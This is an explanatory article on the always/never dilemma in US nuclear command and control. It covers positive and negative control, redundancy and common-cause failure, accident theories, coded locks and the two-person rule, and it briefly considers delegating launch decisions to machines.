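# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and control

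## What the always/never dilemma is

The always/never dilemma is a problem in nuclear command and control, the arrangements by which a state manages its nuclear weapons and, if its leaders so decide, fires them. The dilemma arises because these arrangements can fail in two opposite ways. A president whose country is under attack may issue a valid launch order that never reaches the crews because the attack has destroyed the radio links. Or an officer with a working weapon may fire it without an order. An enemy who expects orders to get lost has less reason to fear retaliation, and an officer who fires without orders could start a nuclear war that no government chose.

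The always/never dilemma is that nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered but never without proper authorization, as Arceneaux (2023) puts it in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, set out the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over US nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear weapons, insiders speak of the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason".

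Many measures that serve one of the two demands weaken the other. Arceneaux gives two examples. If leaders grant lower commanders authority in advance, which is known as pre-delegation, forces can respond faster, but fewer people stand between a weapon and its use. If leaders add layers of oversight, the response slows and an enemy has a better chance of destroying the weapons or the leadership first. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan, another political scientist, wrote that military commands "have been asked to do the impossible". Politicians wanted them ready to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice every day of the year. Some measures avoid the trade-off. For example, a second type of sensor can expose a false alarm without making it harder for crews to fire.

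Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand and call the result a trilemma. Policymakers also wanted civilian control of nuclear weapons "far in excess" of what they required for conventional ones. This demand is separate from "never". If a general fires after Washington is destroyed, using written authority the president gave in advance, the weapons have worked and nobody has broken a rule, but a soldier has made the decision.

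The United States meets the third demand by giving the president sole authority over nuclear use. That rule rests largely on policy tradition and was first codified in a 1948 National Security Council paper, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority. The drawback is that the whole arsenal depends on one person being alive, reachable and making the right decision.

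### Positive and negative control

Specialists use the term "positive control" for measures on the always side, which ensure that crews receive an authorized order and can act on it. "Negative control" covers the measures that stop anyone from using a weapon without a valid order.

Officials set numerical standards for both the "always" and the "never" side of the dilemma. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Hayes (2026) examined a testing instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. STRATCOM treats positive control as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and complete every step needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The time is counted from when the message is sent until the weapon is released, including decoding and authentication. For the radio link between airborne launch-control aircraft and the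 missile silos, STRATCOM considers 99% connectivity over a year satisfactory and anything below 96% unacceptable. Hayes objects that STRATCOM leaves the crews' probability of success out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. Commanders may therefore trust the whole system more than the tests justify.

The never side has much stricter limits, at least for accidents. The design criteria in *Nuclear Surety* limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a credible accident. These limits and STRATCOM's figure measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough sign of priorities. The limits also don't cover the chance that an officer disobeys, which is far harder to estimate than how a circuit behaves in a fire.

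During the Cold War, "positive control" was the name of a procedure that belongs on the never side of the dilemma. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bomber force, would launch its alert aircraft on warning of an attack and send them toward their targets. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described how crews had to turn around if they reached a set point on their route without coded orders to proceed. SAC applied the same rule to bombers on airborne alert. In late 1958 it kept nuclear-armed B-52s continuously in the air on a route over Canada and Greenland, and the National Security Archive notes that their crews stayed in their orbits unless they received a "go-code".

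SAC first called the procedure "Fail Safe", but by 1958 it had been renamed "Positive Control", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*. The new name is misleading because the bombers returned home if they heard nothing. A radio failure therefore did not lead to an attack, which is what negative control is meant to ensure.

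The procedure did help the always side in another way, by getting aircraft off the ground before enemy missiles could destroy them. The Air Force chief of staff made this argument in the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, also from 1958. He expected future warning radars to pick up false targets. SAC could recall bombers launched on a false alarm, but not missiles, so he had told it to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defense emergency.

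President Eisenhower asked whether crews who had heard nothing could stay in the air for a set time, in case a late order reached them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff liked the idea, but their planners had already planned flights at the aircraft's maximum range to cover all the targets, so only a small percentage of the force had enough fuel to wait.

The Department of Defense now uses "positive control" in yet another sense. In *Nuclear Surety*, it mostly means secure custody of a weapon. Hayes and other current writers on command and control use the phrase for the always side of the dilemma.

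### Three kinds of wrongful use

"Never" covers several events, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another. An accident is a launch or detonation that nobody intended, caused by mishandling, poor design, a fire or a crash. Unauthorized use occurs when someone who holds a weapon deliberately fires it without a valid order. Arceneaux includes both the officer who sets out to evade the chain of command and the one who fires without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun his position. Mistaken authorized use follows a genuine order given for a bad reason. A president might respond to a false warning or be in no condition to decide.

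Coded locks on weapons, known as permissive action links (PALs), address only unauthorized use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that they "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts", not that they prevent them indefinitely. The delay gives guards time to recover a weapon. The two-person rule, which bars anyone from acting alone on a nuclear weapon, has a similar purpose. Accidents call for other devices, such as barriers that keep stray electricity away from the firing circuit and components that fail early in a fire, leaving the weapon inoperable.

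Locks cannot prevent mistaken but authorized use, because the right person sends the right codes, the crews authenticate them, and every safeguard opens as designed. Protection has to come before the order, from accurate warning, time to think and advisers willing to object. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) draws on his experience as a Pentagon official to argue that an authorized decision is not enough. It must also be "legitimate, rational, and well informed", he writes, yet most of the engineering effort has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides.

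Davis's example is the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, when Nixon was drinking heavily and sleeping little. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders, particularly nuclear ones, unless he or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had cleared them. Schlesinger said in a later interview that he had only wanted to protect the proper chain of command. If the first account is true, the only check on a bad order was one a cabinet member had improvised.

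Analysts disagree about how likely a mistaken launch order is, a problem that better locks would not solve. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service want to end the option of launching promptly, because the United States received false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War, and a president who had acted on one would have started a nuclear war. Others answer that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

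### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that carry warnings up to the president and orders down to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the US version has 250 separate systems. Infrared satellites detect missile launches, and ground radars track the missiles. Officers compare the two because US practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles. The commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) then judges whether an attack on the continent is under way, and an emergency conference connects the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders. The president chooses a response, usually from prepared plans in a satchel that a military aide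 carries, proves his identity with codes from a card, and gives the order to the Pentagon and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM). An emergency action message goes out to the crews of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, who decode it, authenticate it and launch.

### Decapitation

An enemy can try to break this chain through decapitation, an attack that kills the few leaders who can order nuclear use or cuts them off from their forces. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, allowing for the mechanical steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide.

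The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, expects that an attacker would make the command network a high-priority target, and that the blasts, radiation and electromagnetic pulse could disrupt cable, radio and satellite links. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* predicts that some systems would work through nuclear effects and others would be disrupted for minutes to hours. The United States therefore built command bunkers at Raven Rock and Mount Weather, and keeps aircraft that can take over if the fixed command centers are gone. One of them, the E-6B, can launch land-based missiles itself.

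Replacing a dead president is harder than replacing a command center. By law, the office passes to the vice president, then the speaker of the House and on down a list, but Feaver and Geers point out that an attack could kill or isolate many of these successors at once. They also doubt that more than a handful of the successors would be ready to manage a nuclear war.

Davis sees two broad ways to keep an authorized order possible: ensure that leaders survive long enough to give one, or delegate the authority beforehand. Leaders might ride out the attack, or they might order a launch before the enemy's warheads land, which leaves very little time to check the warning. Pre-delegation gives more people the power to fire. So the fear of decapitation pushes a state toward measures that raise the risk of wrongful use.

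Davis reports that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s found that the United States could still retaliate massively after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently. He thinks the country could reasonably delay its response to a surprise attack for many hours. If he is right, the "always" requirement does not demand immediate retaliation, and a state whose submarines would survive can accept more checks on launching its weapons than Cold War planners allowed. His argument is weaker for a state with a small arsenal that one strike might destroy.

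### Humans in and on the loop

Two phrases from the debate over military automation describe the role people play in such a chain. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the system acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.

If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, injury or a dead radio, a system with a human in the loop does not fire, much as SAC's bombers turned back without a go-code. A system with a human on the loop carries on unless its designers have made it stop when contact fails. Requiring approval in the loop therefore favors the never side, while supervision on the loop favors the always side. US policy for nuclear weapons is to keep a human in the loop. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, applied this to "all actions critical to informing and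 executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use.

The United States came to favor the never side in its nuclear forces, which raises the question of whether the same preference would keep armed forces from delegating command to AI. The question arises first for nuclear weapons and then for conventional forces, where a wrongful shot does less harm and a delay may lose the battle.

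## Theory: why guarding against one failure invites the other

A state could in principle avoid much of the always/never dilemma by adding people in the right arrangement, but the simple arithmetic behind this depends on an assumption that real organizations rarely meet.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer without a valid order fires with probability 0.001, and an officer with a valid order fails to act with probability 0.01. If two officers must agree before a weapon can fire, a wrongful launch requires both to fire without a valid order, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But a proper launch also requires both officers to act, and the chance that at least one fails to is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. This rule makes wrongful launch a thousand times rarer but failure to launch about twice as likely. Letting either officer fire alone would make failure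 to launch rarer but wrongful launch more likely.

Suppose there are five of these two-officer crews and a launch goes ahead when any two crews act, an arrangement loosely like that of US land-based missile squadrons. A proper order fails only if four or all five crews fail. If f is the failure rate of one crew, 0.0199, the chance of that is f⁵ + 5f⁴(1 − f), or about 8 in 10 million. A wrongful launch needs two crews to act wrongly. Each crew has about a one in a million chance of doing so, and there are ten possible pairs, so the chance is about 10 × (one in a million)², or 1 in 100 billion.

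| Arrangement | Wrongful launch | Failure to launch when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two officers, either may fire | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two officers who must agree | 1 in a million | 2 in 100 |
| Five two-officer crews, any one suffices | 5 in a million | 3 in a billion |
| Five two-officer crews, any two suffice | 1 in 100 billion | 8 in 10 million |

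The last arrangement beats a lone officer on both counts by a factor of thousands or more. Engineers call this use of spare parts or people redundancy. With enough redundancy, a system can be more reliable than any of its parts, and its chance of failure falls exponentially as redundancy grows. This result goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, and Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes a classic statement of it. If redundancy always worked this way, the always/never dilemma could be solved by spending more.

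### Common causes

Every multiplication above assumes that officers and crews err independently. A common-cause (or "common-mode") failure, in which a single event disables or misleads several parts at once, makes the multiplication invalid.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder or a malfunction sends all five crews a convincing false message. If the message orders a launch, the crews authenticate it and launch, so the chance of wrongful launch is about 1 in 10,000, ten million times the figure in the table. If the message instead cancels a genuine order, the crews stand down, and the chance that the genuine order fails is also about 1 in 10,000, some 130 times the calculated figure. Having fifty crews instead of five would not reduce either risk. Good discipline makes the false launch order more dangerous, because crews who reliably carry out valid orders will just as reliably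 carry out one that only looks valid.

Even partial influence between officers can weaken a two-person safeguard. If each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting wrongfully, and they act independently, the chance that both do so is one in a million. If the second officer goes along with the first's wrongful act one time in ten, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

Pre-delegation creates a common cause of failure by design. As Feaver and Geers note, a commander who is to act after losing contact with Washington must already hold everything needed to issue a legitimate launch order. He can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. The crews' checks, however many there are, protect against an officer acting alone in a bunker but not against this commander.

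Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) to calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts. She notes that this method requires failures to be random and independent, and that software and people satisfy neither condition. She also describes accidents in which no part failed. In one, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead of him and fired a dummy missile, as instructed. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot and the software both did what they were supposed to do, so a calculation based on component failures would have put the risk at zero.

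### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory from cases like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful its staff. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly on the last, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds new interactions.

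Perrow also thought that no organizational structure could suit such a system. Its complexity requires discretion on the spot, because only the people closest to a strange fault can work out what is happening, but its tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because there isn't time for anything else. Nuclear commanders face much the same choice when they decide who may fire.

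Scholars associated with the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed with Perrow. They studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. They attributed this record to backup people and equipment, constant training, a habit of learning from small errors, and leaders who put safety first. They answered Perrow's structural problem by arguing that a good organization can switch between central control and letting people on the spot decide. A carrier is strictly hierarchical, for example, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can halt a landing.

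Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose US nuclear forces because they looked like a strong case for the high-reliability side, with money, discipline and no record of accidental detonation or war. Evidence of normal accidents there would therefore count for more than evidence from a badly run chemical plant. Sagan worked through the records of the 1962 missile crisis, bomber accidents and false warnings, and found many more close calls than the public record had suggested.

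Some safeguards created new hazards. Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether silence from the station meant an attack or a broken line. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the station, the crash would have destroyed both the radar and its backup, and the silence would have looked like an attack.

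In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan attributes the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence, and adds that the military did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. That concession gives the high-reliability school some support. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does defense research, cites a declassified Pentagon assessment that praised the armed forces' conduct in the 1962 crisis, which can be read optimistically as showing that the system was reliable enough to manage its close calls. Sagan's school can cite a near miss that ended safely as evidence of the hazard, while the high-reliability school can cite it as evidence that the safeguards worked.

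The absence of accidental war is not enough to decide between them either. Even if the chance had been 1% every year, there would still have been about a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute with an accident-free record, because he gave no rate at which normal accidents should occur.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was not much worried by this. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Sagan, he argues that the consequences of nuclear war are so plain that any state's leaders will take care. Sagan replies that leaders depend on large organizations to carry out their intentions, and that these organizations run on routines and often focus on narrow measures of success while losing sight of the goal. A missile unit might work hard to shorten its launch time because inspectors measure it, and neglect a hazard that nobody measures.

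### When safeguards breed carelessness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan returned to redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that more guards could produce less security. The cognitive scientist Don Norman summarizes Sagan's reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). The added guards may share a weakness with those already there (the common-cause problem). They may also shirk, each trusting the others to be vigilant. And their presence may lead managers to take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of the job, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket.

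Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. He suspects a smaller group would have caught the mistake, but one crash can't show that, since ten reviewers might have missed it too.

In the example above, one launch officer acting alone goes wrong 1 time in 1,000. Requiring a second officer to agree stops helping only if each becomes about 32 times more careless than an officer acting alone, because 0.032 × 0.032 is roughly 0.001. A second officer who merely copies the first is a much greater threat to the rule than one who pays somewhat less attention.

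In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, changed one assumption. If each added guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks much higher than in Sagan's version, then declines without ever collapsing. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. No public data showed which curve was right.

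Bunn also thinks that adding guards can improve vigilance. Guards who feel hopelessly outgunned may run, and a larger force can pair people on critical tasks so that no insider acts alone. He accepts Sagan's basic claim that guards affect one another's performance, and proposes measuring the effect in mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. The simulation is built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are consistent with one another but not how strong the effects are in real systems.

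Overcompensation is the mechanism that matters most for the always/never dilemma, because leaders can respond to safer weapons by keeping them at higher readiness. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan favors sharing some safety technology with new nuclear states, but he fears that a broad policy of making their weapons safer would persuade them that they could keep large arsenals on high alert. Better locks could then leave the total risk of wrongful use unchanged or increase it.

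### What makes leaders hand authority down

None of this explains why one state keeps launch authority at the top while another passes it to officers in the field. Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (winter 1992–93) proposed two determinants. Reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so he derived them from general principles.

One factor in whether leaders delegate control is time-urgency, meaning how much they need the arsenal to be ready for immediate use. It rises with the likelihood of war and the vulnerability of the weapons and the command system, and it depends on what the arsenal is for. The greater the urgency, the more likely leaders are to delegate, because central control is slower.

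The other determinant is trust between civilians and the military. Feaver expected delegation where the armed forces are strong and fairly autonomous but stay out of politics. He expected rulers to keep tight control where there have been coups, or where they have politicized the army to keep it in check. The two determinants conflict when a ruler has reason to delegate because he fears a surprise attack but also fears his own generals.

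Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested both propositions on India and Pakistan. The two countries share a border and each faced a stronger adversary, yet their systems differed sharply, so time-urgency explained little. The evidence on trust was the opposite of what Feaver predicted. India, which had never had a coup attempt, held authority tightly in civilian hands, while Pakistan, with its history of military rule, delegated more. Arceneaux concludes that armies that intervene in politics win more responsive procedures.

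Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and Pakistan is an awkward test because for much of its nuclear history the armed forces ran the program and there was no civilian ruler to delegate. Feaver's logic may still hold if "trust" means trust between whoever rules and whoever would hold the weapons. Narang argues in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* that every state delegates the ability to use weapons at some point as a crisis deepens, so a theory that sorts states into two types doesn't address when they do it.

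### When the holder of authority is a machine

If copies of the same program, fed by the same sensors, replaced the five crews in ordering or carrying out a launch, they would tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so their five votes would be worth little more than one. If the program wrongly treated 1 false alarm in 1,000 as an attack, so would the whole system. Using different programs would help only to the extent that they made mistakes on different inputs, which is doubtful if they learned from similar data or rely on the same satellites.

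A human check helps if the person knows something that the machine does not. If an officer approves 99 of every 100 recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, the rate of wrongful launch falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000. Sagan's shirking argument suggests that officers would approve recommendations more readily as the machine's record improved. A leader could order them to be more skeptical, but officers who reject more false alarms will probably also reject some genuine warnings, which makes a launch less certain when it is warranted.

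Perrow's theory implies that delegating decisions to a machine would add interactions nobody had foreseen and remove the pauses in which people notice them. A second program to monitor the first would add more of these interactions. High-reliability theory allows more delegation if the organization can rehearse, learn from errors and let someone nearby stop the process. Testers could run a program through far more simulated attacks than a crew sees in a career. However, the simulations would include only events that somebody had thought of, and no country has a record of real nuclear wars to learn from.

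Leveson would bar AI from nuclear command and control altogether because she thinks nobody can currently justify confidence in it. Her objection would stand even if AI made fewer errors than officers do. It also applies in part to the existing US system, which, in Davis's judgment, increasingly depends on software too complex ever to be fully verified.

Unlike an officer, a machine does not panic, hold grudges or want to save its own unit, which gives it one advantage on the never side. The danger of deliberate unauthorized use shifts to the people who can alter its program or inputs. There would be fewer of them than launch officers, but any one of them could affect every weapon at once.

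In Feaver's scheme, a ruler who distrusts his generals must choose between a slow response and arming people who might overthrow him. Automation changes this because a machine can't stage a coup. It lets him respond quickly without trusting officers, though he must still trust its engineers. Feaver's reasoning therefore suggests that regimes that expect a decapitating strike and fear their own armies are the most likely to delegate to machines. But if Arceneaux is right that politically powerful armies shape the command system to suit themselves, those armies might resist a machine that takes over their role.

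The theories do not provide the quantities on which a decision would depend, such as how often a shared error would occur, how far officers would defer to a program, and how likely an enemy strike would be to prevent the president from giving orders. A leader who thought that last probability high enough could accept everything Perrow, Sagan and Leveson have written about accidents and still prefer the machine.

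## Engineering records: locks, codes and the two-person rule

How much redundancy helps depends on which safeguards exist and whether they can fail together, and American engineers documented both at length. The engineer William Stevens worked on preventing weapon accidents and misuse for about three decades, mostly at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US warheads. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) treats safety and use control as separate problems, for which Sandia kept separate hardware and engineering teams.

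Safety concerns accidents and faults, while use control concerns someone who has got past the guards and wants to set the weapon off without authority. For the first weapons with sealed-in nuclear material, the Pentagon's accident limits ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the one-in-a-million limit came later. Use control has no such figure because, in Stevens's view, the risk depends on the particular threat.

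Safety devices and use-control devices are both normally open switches in the circuits that arm the weapon, and the weapon can't work until they close. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to its target, but a use-control switch should close as soon as possible after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready to act. A single switch doing both jobs would therefore close at the wrong time for one of them.

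The first American bombs needed few such controls. Crews stored the nuclear core in a capsule, away from the rest of the bomb, and inserted it only for a strike. Without the core, an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion, a protection Stevens calls absolute rather than probabilistic. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the capsules, so a rogue unit would also have had to get one from the agency's custodian at the storage site, a fairly junior civil servant.

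Keeping the nuclear core apart from the explosives made early weapons slow to prepare. Their batteries also had to be charged in advance and lasted less than a month. Sealed weapons, which entered the stockpile in 1957, held the core permanently inside the explosives, and new batteries could sit inert for years and then deliver power at once. Designers chose the sealed core mainly because it used scarce nuclear material more efficiently. But a sealed weapon always contained everything it needed to detonate, so designers had to rely on switches instead of separation to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation.

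### Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down by parachute with little damage. It behaved as if a crew had armed and released it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

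Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident eight years later. According to Restricted Data (2013), a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, Jones was checking a popular account of the crash and found major errors, including an exaggerated figure for the bomb's power. He still concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and this conclusion is more credible because he was correcting an exaggerated account. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* also quotes his view that this model, the Mark 39, was not safe enough for B-52s on airborne alert.

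The switch held at Goldsboro, but how much luck was involved depends on how easily stray electricity could have moved it. An incident in 1962 suggests that the danger was real. Ground crews unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base and found that a safety switch in each had moved to the armed position. After months of work, a Sandia engineer traced the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft's wiring, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line. This was a common-cause failure, because one nut had defeated the same safeguard in all four bombs. The Pentagon did not classify the event as an accident.

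Stevens traces the Mark 39's weakness to an argument among Sandia's designers in 1955. Don Cotter wanted two arming switches, one in the low-voltage part of the circuit and one in the high-voltage part. Lee Hollingsworth, whose group was designing the Mark 39, thought the low-voltage switch was enough. Neither persuaded the other, so some bombs went into the stockpile with two switches and some with one.

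Engineers also faced pressure to meet schedules. When an engineer on Hollingsworth's projects reported a recurring fault in an arming switch, a Sandia vice president told him that a delay was unacceptable. Stevens took this to mean that some loss of safety was preferable to a delay. The engineer and his colleagues fixed the switch in time.

By January 1961 Sandia had designed a modification that would have made the Goldsboro bombs safer in the crash. The kits were on their way to the Air Force, which had not yet installed them in those bombs. Officials took the remaining bombs of that type off alert only after the accident, and kept them off until crews had installed the kits.

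Later designs put the detonation circuits inside a sealed region that power can enter only through two independent devices called strong links. One responds to a specific signal from the operator, the other to the forces of a normal flight to the target. Engineers tested each link to better than one failure in a thousand, and they reached their one-in-a-million standard by assuming the two would fail independently.

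### Permissive action links

The coded lock grew out of a safety problem. Around 1960 Sandia was equipping warheads with sensors that kept them safe until they detected the acceleration of a launch. The sensors could not work for nuclear demolition charges, because soldiers put those in place by hand. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed only after it received a particular series of electrical pulses. That code could be used in place of the acceleration signal.

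Harold Agnew, a weapon designer at Los Alamos, heard about the switch at a briefing. In December 1960 he went with a congressional committee to inspect American weapons at NATO bases, where the committee found US custody alarmingly weak. He realized that the same switch could keep a weapon unusable until its custodians received the code. The engineers called it a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive action link" (PAL). In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons supporting NATO.

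A permissive action link (PAL) prevents someone who has a weapon from using it without a code, which is held elsewhere. An allied pilot sitting in a loaded aircraft, or an enemy who has overrun a depot, has the weapon but not the code. Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the history of the locks, argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that PALs were meant for these cases rather than for rogue American generals. He notes that the Army wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where invaders might capture them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. With locks, commanders could accept that risk.

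The locks changed a lot over the next 25 years. The U.S. Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) lists several types and the weapons that carried them. Its catalog date is probably too early, because the paper refers to the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.

| Type | Code | Weapons | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later up to five | Demolition charges, artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | From the early 1960s; still on about half of US nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981 |
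| Category A | One four-digit code, entered on the ground | Pershing missile | From the early 1960s |
| Category B | One four-digit code, which aircrew could enter from the cockpit | B28, B43, B53 and early B61 bombs, Walleye glide bomb | From the 1960s |
| Category D | Several six-digit codes, limited tries | Lance missile, later B61 bombs, newer artillery shells | From the 1970s |
| Category F | Twelve digits, limited tries | Newer weapons | By the late 1980s |

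Later Category B locks also limited the number of wrong entries, as did Category C, which most lists omit. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, a six-digit code a million and a twelve-digit code a trillion, but the length of the code matters much less when the lock limits wrong entries.

Having several codes also helped the always side. With Category D, a commander could use a single message to unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Other codes let crews practice without unlocking anything. The Department of Defense also describes "command disablement", which lets people deliberately wreck a weapon's critical parts, and protective systems that may do the same when they detect tampering. These features help the never side but hurt the always side, because a weapon that disables itself by mistake cannot be used until a factory repairs it.

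The armed services had objected that locks might fail when crews needed them, and problems with the early equipment gave some support to that objection. In Europe, the batteries and chargers for the first code-entry sets were unreliable. A flat battery could have stopped a crew with a valid order and the right code from unlocking a weapon. Sandia sent two engineers to fix the problems on site, where some officers were angry that civilians had pushed the equipment on them before it was ready.

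### Two people, from storage to launch

A permissive action link (PAL) offers little protection against the people who hold its code. The two-person rule guards against them. Each of the two must know the job well enough to notice when the other does something wrong, so just having two people in the room doesn't satisfy the rule.

Custodians also applied the two-person rule to the codes. With some early four-digit locks, each of two custodians knew only two of the digits. For weapons assigned to allied forces, NATO commanders send authority to the allied unit and American commanders send it to the American custodians, who hand over the weapon only when valid orders have arrived by both routes.

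Minuteman is a land-based missile that the United States has kept on alert since 1962. In an underground Minuteman control center, two officers decode the launch message and check it against authentication material stored there. Each officer has a key, and they have to turn their keys together in switches too far apart for one person to operate both.

One crew's command is normally not enough to launch Minuteman missiles. A squadron has fifty missiles and five control centers, and a prompt launch takes commands, usually called votes, from two centers. Other crews can send a command that blocks a launch they believe is wrong. The arrangement also supports the "always" requirement, because each crew can control the whole squadron if the others are dead. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 who later became a leading critic of the command system, had primary responsibility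 for ten missiles and backup responsibility for forty more, according to the National Park Service.

The aircraft that can launch these missiles by radio are a further backup. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, they would work even if every underground crew were compromised. But they also add another group of people who must be trustworthy and another set of codes to protect. Teams visit the silos every year to change the Minuteman codes, and each visit can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

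The armed forces also screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, commanders and medical staff review these people's health, conduct and judgment, and suspend or remove those they doubt. Screening addresses the chance that both members of a pair are unfit, which the two-person rule cannot do. It depends on supervisors noticing trouble and being willing to lose a trained officer over it.

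In July 2008 three members of a Minuteman crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while they had launch-code devices with them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force removed all three from missile duty and docked their pay, and that it disciplined six other officers, including two squadron commanders. The two-person rule failed because all three were tired after a long shift, and requiring more people would not have prevented that.

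### Submarines without codes

For most of the Cold War, and for some years after it, American missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from outside the vessel. The Navy argued that they didn't need one because an enemy could hardly capture a submarine on patrol, no foreign crew had custody of the missiles, and radio contact with a submerged vessel was slow and uncertain. It relied on its crews instead. Officers working in pairs authenticated the order, the captain announced it over the public address system, several people held separate keys, and a launch needed the cooperation of much of the crew.

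This made it very hard for a single officer to fire, but it protected less well against a whole crew that wrongly believed that it should fire. Crew members on patrol live together for months, hear the same news and take orders from the same captain, so their agreement is far from independent.

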